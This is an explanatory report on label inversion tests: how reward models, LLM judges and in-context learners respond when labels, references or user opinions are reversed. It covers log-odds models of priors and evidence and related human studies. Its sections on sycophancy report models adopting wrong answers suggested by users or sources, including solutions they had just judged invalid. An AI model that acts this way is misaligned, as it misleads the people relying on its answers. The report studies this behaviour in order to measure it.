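# Label inversion tests: do reward models, AI judges and other evaluators follow evidence or priors?

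## What a label inversion test is

A label inversion test measures how a person or model judges a case when a label attached to it is reversed. The experimenter changes only the label and checks whether the verdict changes. The label may be the class of an example, a user's preference between two texts, the reference answer to a question, an author's name or a user's stated opinion. Researchers treat the result as a sign of what the verdict is based on.

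In one label inversion test, a language model has to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The prompt contains 32 reviews, 16 of each kind, with every label reversed, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". The model then has to label a new, clearly favourable review. If it answers "positive", it has gone by the ordinary meaning of the words, and if it answers "negative", it has picked up the reversed rule from the examples. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports this experiment on film reviews and other short texts. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning, while several of the largest followed the reversed labels.

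In this report, an evaluator is any person or model that gives a verdict. Its prior is the verdict it would give without the label under test, based on its training or default standards. Evidence is information in the case that should affect the verdict. The natural condition presents an item with its original labels, and the inverted condition presents the same item with the labels reversed. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change between the two conditions.

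### The evaluators

The film-review case depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Each example with its label is a demonstration. Wei and colleagues point out that demonstrations can help a model by showing it the format of a task it already knows how to do, or by teaching it a rule linking inputs to labels. With correct labels, both routes lead to the same answer, so an experimenter has to reverse the labels to tell them apart.

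A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the standard method, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The resulting scores average over the preferences of everyone who supplied comparisons, so some researchers build personalised reward models. These also receive a few of one user's past choices and should score new responses by that user's taste.

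An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. In question answering, it typically receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

Developers rely on both kinds of evaluator because people cannot read everything that AI systems write. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward models stand in for human judgement during training and spare developers the cost of manual evaluation. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM judges have become the dominant way to grade question answering because they scale well and correlate strongly with human annotators. But agreement with people on ordinary cases doesn't show how an evaluator reached its verdict. An error in a reward model also spreads to the next model, because training pushes that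 model towards whatever scores highly.

### A precedent with human subjects

Psychologists ran a test of this kind on people before LLM judges existed. In 2013, Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,111 US adults what a small table of made-up results showed (*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, 2017). In one version, the results were presented as a trial of a skin cream. Yu and Opfer, who later reused the task, report that the table put 223 patients who used the cream in the first column and 75 in the second, and 107 and 21 of those who didn't use it (*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, 2024). Some participants saw the columns headed "Rash got better" and "Rash got worse", in that order, while others saw the same numbers with the headings swapped.

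The correct reading comes from comparing proportions. With "better" over the first column, 75% of the cream users improved (223 of 298), compared with 84% of non-users (107 of 128), so the data are evidence against the cream. With the headings swapped, those percentages are the shares who got worse, so the data are evidence for it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts give the wrong answer under either set of headings. One shortcut compares 223 with 75, which ignores the untreated patients, and the other compares 223 with 107, which ignores the group sizes.

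Two further versions used the same numbers with a different story. The rows represented cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns represented falls and rises in crime. The two versions again had the headings in opposite orders. Each participant saw only one of the four versions. The researchers also recorded political outlook and numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers, which they scored from 0 to 9.

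59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, politics made no meaningful difference and numeracy helped. Three quarters of those at or above the 90th percentile in numeracy answered correctly. In the handgun version, only 57% of the same group did, and politics mattered a great deal. The researchers' statistical model compared partisans who would welcome the correct answer with partisans who would find it unwelcome. Among people with low numeracy (three questions right), the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly. Among people with high numeracy (seven right), the gap was 45 points. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a wide margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

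Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of political disagreement about facts. If people disagree because they understand data poorly, the gap should shrink as numeracy rises. It should grow if they are protecting the beliefs of their group, because numerate people will do the hard arithmetic only when the easy answer is unwelcome. The researchers took the result as support for the second explanation, and the effect became known as "motivated numeracy". They also found that participants of average outlook and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. They had not predicted this, and suggest that many people across the political spectrum already expected a gun ban to fail.

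The claim about numeracy has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment on gun control and four other divisive topics. They used 2,355 Americans from a probability-based panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped about equally whether the answer suited them or not (the estimated interaction was 0.002, with a p-value of 0.94). Among earlier attempts, Stagnaro and colleagues cite one independent replication, from Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures is *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, which tested reasoning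 about immigration policy and found the partisan effect but no stronger polarisation among the highly numerate.

It is also unclear whether people misread the table out of group loyalty or because of their prior beliefs. Someone who thinks that gun bans reduce crime may misread it because of that belief, without wanting to please a group. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 US adults and found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their prior attitude to the issue, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues measured both influences together and found a separate effect of each, about 8 points for political identity and 6 for prior belief. The difficulty of reading the data also has a large effect. When Yu and Opfer showed the same data on number lines instead of in a table, accuracy rose by 75 percent, whatever the topic and whichever side the data favoured.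 An evaluator can therefore miss a reversal because it cannot read the evidence, even if its prior has little influence.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models for this general kind of motivated reasoning. Instead of the numeracy table, it used four other political experiments, on subjects such as energy law, fracking and tax cuts. The original experimenters had varied cues such as which party backed a policy, or whether participants would have to justify their party loyalty afterwards. If models reasoned as people do, their average answers should rise and fall across the conditions as the human averages did. No model's answers correlated strongly with the human pattern in any of the four studies. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study, and many were close to zero.

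That is weak evidence about how models weigh labels. Most of the runs gave the model no political identity for the cues to appeal to. Other researchers have reported human-like motivated reasoning in models with an assigned persona, but Pate and colleagues did not find it even when they added demographic details in one of the four studies. Because of refusals, only three of the ten models answered often enough to count in all four studies. All ten were small or older models, well behind the best systems of late 2026.

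### When the verdict should change

Swapping the headings on the skin-cream table reverses what the numbers mean, so a competent reader has to reverse the answer. This is a sensitivity test, an inversion after which a good evaluator should change its verdict. Lee and colleagues built one for LLM judges that grade answers against a supplied reference. In one example, they change the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judge should then change its verdict on a candidate answer that names Lehmann from "incorrect" to "correct", and on one that names Buffon from "correct" to "incorrect", regardless of which answer it believes is true.

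In an invariance test, a good evaluator should keep its verdict. Suppose a judge compares two essays, one under a well-known professor's name and the other under a student's, and the experimenter swaps the names. If the task is to pick the better-argued essay, the judge should pick the same text again, because the texts haven't changed. A flip rate of 90% would be a very poor result here, though it would be close to ideal for the goalkeeper references.

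Whether an inversion should change an evaluator's answer depends on the task. If the judge had been told to say which goalkeeper really fits the question, even if that meant ignoring the reference, it would have been right to stick to Buffon. The motivated numeracy experiment included both kinds of comparison. Swapping the headings changed the correct answer, while switching the topic from skin cream to handguns left the arithmetic the same and should not have affected anyone's accuracy.

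### Reversing, randomising, replacing and removing labels

Reversing labels is one of several ways an experimenter can change them, and the others are used to answer different questions. Imagine two extreme evaluators in the film-review task: one that understands reviews perfectly and ignores the demonstrations, and one that knows nothing about reviews but learns a perfect rule from the demonstrations. Their expected accuracy on new reviews would be as follows, where the right answer for an admiring review is "positive" or, with neutral symbols, the symbol that the demonstrations assign to such reviews.

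| Labels on the demonstrations | Goes only by the meaning of the reviews | Goes only by the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 50% |
| Neutral symbols ("foo", "bar") | 50% | 100% |
| No demonstrations | 100% | 50% |

Random labels contain no usable information, and in a task with two classes they amount to reversing half the labels. If accuracy, measured against the original labels, drops to 50% under random labels, the model may have been learning from the labels, or the contradictory examples may have disrupted it. Reversed labels still follow a consistent rule, and a model's accuracy can fall well below 50% only if the model applies that rule.

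A neutral symbol such as "foo" has no ordinary meaning that could conflict with the demonstrations. Neutral symbols therefore test whether a model can learn a new rule at all, while reversed labels test whether it follows the rule over a prior. These abilities can change in opposite directions. When Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had received extra training on written instructions, the extra training improved performance with neutral symbols but made the models less likely to follow reversed labels.

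Removing the demonstrations changes the most, because the texts and format disappear along with the labels. Wang and colleagues found that removal and reversal can give very different results for personalised reward models, which receive a user's past choices in the prompt. On one dataset, including those choices raised a Qwen-based model's accuracy on the training data from about 48% to 97%. But when the researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" throughout a user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite taste, the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had initially got right, averaged over the settings tested. The researchers suspect that the models picked up cues from the history other than the user's taste, such as the kind of question the user tends to ask.

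The table below lists the main inversion designs. When the inverted label is a user's stated opinion, the concern is sycophancy, which means moving towards the user's view without being given a reason to.

| What the experimenter reverses | Who takes the test | What a good evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Column headings on a table of results | People | Reverse the answer |
| Labels on demonstrations in a prompt | Language models | Follow the reversed labels, if the task is to apply the rule shown |
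| "Chosen" and "rejected" in a user's history | Personalised reward models | Reverse the prediction where it depends on that user's taste |
| The reference answer | LLM judges | Grade against the new reference, if told to do so |
| Authors' names | LLM judges and human annotators | Keep the verdict, if the task is to judge the text |
| A user's stated opinion | Chat models and LLM judges | Keep the verdict, unless the user gives a reason |
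| Labels in training data | Classifiers and reward models | Learn the reversed rule if it is intended, resist it if the labels are errors |

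## What a changed or unchanged verdict can show

Reversed labels can make an evaluator much less sure of its answer without changing the answer. A flip rate doesn't measure this loss of confidence. To detect it, an experimenter needs the probability of each answer, which can come from the model's output probabilities or from the share of repeated runs that end in that answer.

### Separating the labels' pull from the prior's

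A simple model splits this probability into a part due to the prior and a part due to the labels. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of about 2.9. Let b be the prior's pull towards the usual answer and e the pull of the labels. The original labels push towards the usual answer and the reversed labels push against it:

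- log-odds of the usual answer in the natural condition = b + e
- log-odds of the usual answer in the inverted condition = b − e

Adding the two readings cancels e, and subtracting them cancels b. So b is half their sum and e is half their difference.

Suppose an evaluator gives the usual answer with probability 0.95 in the natural condition and 0.60 in the inverted one. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so b is about 1.67 and e is about 1.27. The prior alone would produce the usual answer 84% of the time. The original labels multiply the odds by about 3.6, and the reversed labels divide them by the same amount. That is a large effect, but the usual answer remains more likely in both conditions, so the verdict does not flip.

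The verdict flips only if e is larger than b, so an evaluator with no prior flips under even a tiny pull from the labels. If it gives the usual answer 55% of the time with the original labels and 45% with the reversed ones, b is 0 and e is 0.2. Its more likely answer flips, although the labels have only about a sixth of the pull they had in the first example. Any measure that counts final answers has this limitation, including the "semantic override rate" in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

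Real models show the same discrepancy between answers and probabilities. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) randomised the labels on demonstrations in a film-review task. Only one of the four Falcon models they tested lost much accuracy, but all four gave the correct labels less probability than they did after correct demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues also dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that small models don't change their predictions when they see reversed labels. In their own tests, small models often became less certain.

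### Where the simple model fails

The calculation assumes that the prior and the labels add up without affecting each other, and that original and reversed labels have equally strong effects. Any two readings give values for b and e, so they can't test either assumption. A third reading without labels can help, because its log-odds should equal b. Suppose the evaluator in the first example gives the usual answer 90% of the time without labels (log-odds of 2.20). Then the original labels added only 0.75 and the reversed ones subtracted 1.79. The average is still 1.27, but the evaluator responded more than twice as strongly to the reversed labels.

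*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) takes this approach with scientific evidence. It measures how far each model's log-odds move from the forecast it made before seeing any evidence, so a model gets no credit for its prior.

When a test supplies labels through demonstrations, it can be hard to measure how the model would answer without them. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), models that received no demonstrations almost never produced either of the permitted labels in 47 of 50 conditions. An experimenter can still compare the probabilities of the two labels, but the model would almost never have given either one as its answer. Two ways of measuring the prior in that study agreed on its direction only 73% of the time.

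The most direct test of the adding-up assumption comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They measured how probable a model found each possible answer to a problem. Then they put one answer into the prompt, as a statement by the user or as the output of a tool, and measured again. Their equation is close to the simple model, but it gives the prior a weight, w:

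final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + pull of the evidence

An ideal Bayesian reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, has a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so the suggested answer weakened the prior's influence as well as adding its own. When w is below 1, b measures only the weakened prior. If w were 0.4 in the first example, a b of 1.67 would correspond to original log-odds of about 4.2, or a probability of 98.5%.

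The weight also depended on the source, and in all nine models it was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from the user. An experimenter who changes a label's source along with its content may therefore change b as well as e.

The effects of several pieces of evidence don't just add up. Kawada and Kellis found that a second message supporting the same answer added less than the first, and that later messages had more influence. Models largely discounted exact repetitions. Kossen and colleagues found a similar order effect in demonstrations. When models had seen equal numbers of original and reversed labels, their predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. An experimenter who doesn't vary the order can mistake this effect for a stronger or weaker prior.

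In other settings, adding the effects of the prior and the evidence predicts a model's behaviour well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) combined demonstrations with activation steering, which pushes a model towards some behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They treated steering as a change to the prior and demonstrations as evidence. The two effects added up in log-odds, and the resulting equation predicted behaviour in held-out conditions with an average correlation of 0.98 across five tasks. The equation failed when steering was very strong, because answers then drifted towards chance.

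### When keeping the prior is reasonable

An evaluator can read every reversed label correctly and still be right to keep its usual answer. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the usual rule for labelling film reviews over the reversed rule, and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong by accident. A favourable review then has a 90% chance of being labelled "negative" under the reversed rule and a 10% chance under the usual one. By Bayes' theorem, each such example multiplies the odds of the reversed rule by 9.

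Six examples multiply the odds for the reversed rule by 531,441, which leaves the usual rule ahead by 1.9 to 1. A seventh puts the reversed rule ahead by almost 5 to 1. If the evaluator assigns each label a 30% chance of being wrong, each example multiplies the odds by only 70/30, or about 2.3, and it takes seventeen examples to put the reversed rule ahead. In general, the number of examples needed is the first whole number above ln(prior odds)/ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the probability the evaluator assigns to a label being wrong. As q approaches 50%, that number grows without limit.

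The table shows what an experimenter would see if the evaluator also misread 5% of new reviews. Such an evaluator gives the usual answer only 95% of the time, even when it assigns the usual rule a probability of 1.

| Reversed examples | Usual answer, if it believes 10% of labels are wrong | Usual answer, if it believes 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 6 | 64% | 95% |
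| 7 | 21% | 95% |
| 8 | 7% | 95% |
| 16 | 5% | 56% |
| 17 | 5% | 37% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% |

Five reversed examples reduce the odds of the usual rule from a million to one to 17 to one, but make the usual answer only slightly less common. Five correctly labelled examples cannot raise the frequency of that answer above 95%. The two-reading calculation would give an e of about 0.4 here and suggest that the labels hardly mattered, even though the evaluator used every one. Reversed and correct labels affect its belief about the rule equally strongly in opposite directions, but they do not affect its answers equally. An experimenter could easily conclude from five examples that the evaluator ignores labels, but would conclude from eight that it follows them.

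This count treats labelling errors as independent. If one annotator swapped two columns in a spreadsheet, all the labels would be wrong together, and seven labels would be little better evidence than one. An evaluator that allows for this possibility should need more examples, or some other sign that the reversal is deliberate. But if the prompt contains a clear instruction to apply the rule shown, the accuracy of the labels no longer matters, and odds of a million to one against the reversed rule are much too high.

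### Bayesian accounts of real models

Several researchers have fitted equations of this kind to language models. Bigelow and colleagues included a test with reversed labels, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to classify sentences from financial news after demonstrations with the three sentiment labels rearranged. With b again standing for the prior's pull towards the usual answer, their equation without steering is:

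log-odds of the usual answer after N examples = b − γN^(1 − α)

γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. The reversed rule becomes the more probable one when N reaches (b/γ)^(1/(1 − α)). If α is 0, every example counts equally, as in the film-review calculation. If α were 0.5, the same prior and the same γ of ln 9 would require 40 examples instead of seven. The full equation, which includes steering, predicted held-out results on the financial task with a correlation of 0.96. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the rearranged labels than to adopt the personas in Bigelow and colleagues' other tests.

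*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, by Lin and Lee (2024), explains why the first few labels may have little effect. In their mathematical model, a small number of examples mostly helps a system recognise a familiar task. Film reviews with reversed labels still look like a film-review task, so the system may apply the usual rule. With more examples, it begins to learn the relationship between texts and labels. The theory predicts that examples with random or biased labels will help at first and then do harm as their number grows. Lin and Lee found this pattern in several models, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B.

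*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) explains differences between models in Bayesian terms, treating the prior as a number of imaginary past observations. The larger that number, the more slowly predictions change. On this account, larger models adapt to reversed labels more readily because their priors are equivalent to fewer observations. The prior may also depend on the rule. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) assumes that a more complex rule starts with lower odds and therefore needs more examples.

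A good fit to a Bayesian equation doesn't prove that a model reasons in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian equation with three others on seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian equation and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. The researchers conclude only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning. On small models trained on artificial data, however, the Bayesian equation was best at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%.

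Its separate terms for the prior and the speed of learning are also useful. When Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that instruction training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. Training could likewise change an evaluator's b but not its e, and a test with only a few examples would wrongly suggest that training had changed how the evaluator uses evidence.

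Coin flips allow a stricter test, because the correct probability after each flip is known exactly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly updated as they should, and that most errors came from poor priors. In *BayesBench* (2026), however, smaller models often stayed too close to 50% over 100 flips, while larger ones frequently became far more confident than the flips justified. A large e can therefore mean that an evaluator is overreacting to labels.

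The reversed-label results of Kossen and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with a simple Bayesian account. Accuracy on the reversed labels rose above guessing, but the models' certainty then levelled off, even when demonstrations filled the whole prompt. A Bayesian learner that gives the reversed rule any chance should keep moving towards it. Telling the models about the reversal helped at first but did not remove the gap. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the plateau may not apply to current systems.

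### Rival explanations and their controls

An unchanged verdict has at least three possible explanations: the prior is too strong for the labels to overcome, the labels have no influence, or the evaluator discounts them for good reason. A changed verdict may reflect use of the evidence, but it may also come from copying a frequent label, giving the answer that the prompt suggests or the user seems to want, or random variation. The table lists a control for each pair.

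| Explanations to separate | Control | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior or no influence | Replace the labels with neutral symbols | Accuracy above chance shows that the labels can have an influence |
| Strong prior or reasonable distrust | Vary the stated reliability of the labels and the number of examples | With distrust, each example counts for more once the labels are said to be reliable |
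| No influence or reasonable distrust | Vary the stated reliability of the labels | With no influence, the log-odds never move |
| Evidence or copying | Use each label equally often and vary which comes last | Copying no longer favours the reversed answer |
| Evidence or compliance | Keep the claim and change its support, then change who will see the answer | Use of evidence varies with the support, and a wish to please varies with the audience |
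| Copying or compliance | Keep the label frequencies and remove the instruction or user's opinion | Copying continues and compliance stops |
| Random variation or evidence, copying or compliance | Repeat the natural condition | Random variation produces as many changes without a reversal |

A strong prior and reasonable distrust of the labels are easy to confuse, because different combinations of the two can change the verdict after the same number of examples. An evaluator with prior odds of a million to one and an assumed label error rate of 10% changes its answer at the seventh example. So does one with prior odds of 206 to one and an assumed error rate of 30%. Each example shifts the log-odds by 2.2 in the first case and by 0.85 in the second, so testing with several different numbers of examples can distinguish the two evaluators when a single test cannot.

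A model that learns from neutral symbols may still ignore labels with familiar meanings. Kossen and colleagues used "A" and "B" in place of "negative" and "positive", and models learned either assignment about equally well. They learned these labels more slowly than the usual ones and faster than reversed ones, as one would expect if a prior helped with the usual labels and hindered with the reversed ones.

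### Evidence or copying

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strong copying can be. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters saw eight demonstrations, then had to say whether a new description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs. With four labels of each kind, they recognised 51% to 86%. One model fell from 42% to zero when the number of "cat" labels rose from seven to eight. In another, the middle layers still favoured the correct answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it.

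Eight identical labels could also be good evidence that the answer is always "cat", as Liu acknowledges. So Liu ran another test using a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels. Four models gave these words between 42% and 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat such varied nonsense as uninformative, and concludes that models retrieve answers from the set of labels they have seen. But eight examples in which the answer is never an animal are also some evidence that the next answer won't be one. The experiment shows that labels can change a model's answer without the model learning any link between text and label, but it doesn't rule out the Bayesian account.

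Balanced labels remove most of this problem in a reversal test. If half the demonstrations say "positive" and half say "negative", a model can't choose an answer by copying the more frequent label. A model that consistently gives the reversed answer must have connected the labels with the texts. Kossen and colleagues found clear evidence that models can make this connection. They asked models to identify which of two researchers had written each of a set of private messages, a task that could not have appeared in the training data. Nearly all the models did better than chance.

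### Evidence or compliance

Compliance is harder to rule out, because a user's claim can be both a request for agreement and a piece of information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) separated the two by varying the source of the claim. They took questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the source had a better stated record of accuracy. When the user supported one wrong answer and an apparently more trustworthy source supported another, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

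The researchers also varied whether they told the models that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which is evidence against a tendency to please the user as the main cause. The result doesn't rule out a more general habit of accepting whatever the prompt asserts, because a source's record is also a claim in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted the same wrong number more often when a user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote that they believed it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points.

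Another control is to ask the evaluator to check the suggested answer separately. Kawada and Kellis did this with logic puzzles whose solutions must satisfy a list of conditions. Eleven of twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions when asked to check them. But when asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions offered as suggestions, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of those they had rejected. The models could recognize these suggestions as wrong but adopted them anyway, so these changes of answer cannot count as good use of evidence.

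A judge told to grade against a supplied reference should follow it. When the label is only an opinion, Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should assess a change of answer by the support available at the time, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be true.

A model can also resist a user's opinion because it resists new information in general. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so its lower rate with users is not enough to show that it is less sycophantic. An invariance test therefore needs a matching sensitivity test, in which the evaluator receives a good reason to change its verdict.

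### Random variation

Sampling alone can produce many flips. If an evaluator gives the usual answer 80% of the time in both conditions, independent runs of each will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the labels have no effect. The evaluator with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 would have a flip rate of 41% under the same procedure, but 0% if it always gave its more likely answer. Running the natural condition twice gives the baseline flip rate, and answers have to be chosen the same way in every run.

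### Why 50% accuracy is ambiguous

In a two-label task, researchers often score the inverted condition by the share of answers that match the reversed labels. A score of 50% may mean that the evaluator is guessing, that it follows the reversed rule on half the items and the usual rule on the other half, or that it always answers "positive" on a test with equal numbers of each class.

The flip rate may not distinguish the three cases, because half the verdicts change in each of them if the evaluator made no mistakes in the natural condition. The last case is the easiest to spot, because every error falls in one class. An experimenter can separate the other two by checking the probabilities for each item, which are close to 50% for guessing and may be close to 0% or 100% for a mixture of rules. Repeating the test also works if the evaluator samples its answers, since guesses will vary between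 runs. If the evaluator always gives its most likely answer, an identical prompt will normally produce an identical guess, so the experimenter has to change the demonstrations or their order.

The average can also hide an effect that is the same on every item. Suppose the labels have a pull of 2 on every review, while the prior has a pull of 1 on half of the reviews and 3 on the rest. With the original labels, the usual answer has a probability of 95% in the first group and 99% in the second. Reversing the labels lowers these to 27% and 73%, so the evaluator's more likely answer flips on every review in the first group but on none in the second. The score is exactly 50% even though the labels have the same pull on every review, because only the strength of the prior determines which verdicts change.

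## Reversed labels on examples in a prompt

Researchers first changed the labels on demonstrations to find out whether language models learn from them at all. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy fell only slightly. They concluded that models do not learn the link between text and label from a prompt. They argued that demonstrations help by showing which labels are allowed, what the texts look like and how to format an answer.

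Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later on nine classification tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. With Llama 2 70B, the most capable model they tested, random labels lowered the probability of the correct answer on every task. They suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect. The earlier study measured only final answers, not probabilities. It always used 16 demonstrations, although random labels do more harm as the prompt gets longer. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. On some tasks the models may also have been close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

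### The first reversal tests

In 2023, Wei and colleagues reversed labels instead of randomizing them, and increased the reversed share from none to all. They used six two-class tasks, including film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions, with 16 demonstrations of each class. They scored answers against the original labels, so when every label is reversed, a model that follows the reversed labels perfectly gets 0%, and a model that ignores them keeps its usual score.

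OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy when the examples in its prompt had correct labels and 22.5% when all the labels were reversed. With reversed labels, Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Small models' accuracy barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models grow.

The GPT-3 results fit that conclusion poorly. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues class it as small because it behaved like the small models, which makes the claim partly circular. The PaLM comparison is better evidence because those models had the same training data and differed only in size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 1,000 test prompts per dataset and also found that reversed labels affected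 larger models more, with and without instruction training.

That later paper treats reversed labels as noise, so it counts following them as a weakness and describes larger models as easier to mislead. Wei and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a skill. The accuracy figures don't show which description is right, because that depends on whether the person writing the prompt meant the labels to define the task.

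Small models can also learn reversed labels, at least partly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models that included variants of Mamba, a state-space model that processes text using a fixed-size running memory, with under 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate", and every model learned the swap to some extent. Models built on attention, the mechanism behind most language models, improved the most as the number of demonstrations grew.

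### Neutral labels and instruction training

Wei and colleagues also used the neutral labels "foo" and "bar" to check whether models could learn a new rule. Large models lost little accuracy with these labels, but small models lost a lot. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did well above chance. So at least some of the small models' apparent reliance on their priors was a failure to learn from the demonstrations.

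With neutral labels, the instruction-trained version of PaLM 8B scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the original. But when every label was reversed, none of the instruction-trained PaLM models scored below chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training either gave the models stronger priors or made them rely more on the ones they had.

Other kinds of instruction training may not have this effect. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also received instruction training, yet it followed reversed labels better than any PaLM model. Wei and colleagues did not try to isolate the effect of that training by comparing the model with the original GPT-3, because they could not tell what else OpenAI had changed.

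Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the lost ability in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained the instruction-trained PaLM models further on 22 datasets, using prompts without instructions and replacing the label words with symbols drawn from a set of about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and unrelated words. The models could therefore work out the task only from the demonstrations. None of the training prompts contained reversed labels.

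After this training, models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters scored 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points higher on new tasks with reversed labels, but average performance was still not significantly better than guessing. The scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier study. Wei, Hou and colleagues reversed the labels on the test items too, so a model that follows the reversed labels perfectly scores 100% instead of 0%. They also gave only four demonstrations per class, a quarter as many as in the earlier study, so the models had less evidence against their priors.

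Symbol tuning improved accuracy with neutral labels for models of every size, which suggests that it made them rely more on the demonstrations. With ordinary labels and instructions, the larger models improved slightly, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%. The researchers suspect that the small model overfitted and lost useful prior knowledge.

Another remedy is to train the model on the reversed task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which a model must determine whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" reversed, models did very poorly when they only saw demonstrations, but much better when they were also trained on the task.

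### Why certainty levels off

Kossen and colleagues measured the effect of reversed labels at every number of demonstrations, from zero to as many as the model could accept. They could draw a complete learning curve from a single pass through a long prompt, because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it and so predicts each demonstration's label using all the earlier demonstrations.

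The curves for reversed labels levelled off while the models were still much less certain than with the usual labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this gap using entropy, which is 0 when a model is sure of its answer and 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two labels. On film reviews, at the maximum prompt length, entropy was higher with reversed labels than with the usual ones by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter version. On a news task with four topics, however, the larger model had the larger gap, 1.00 compared with 0.75.

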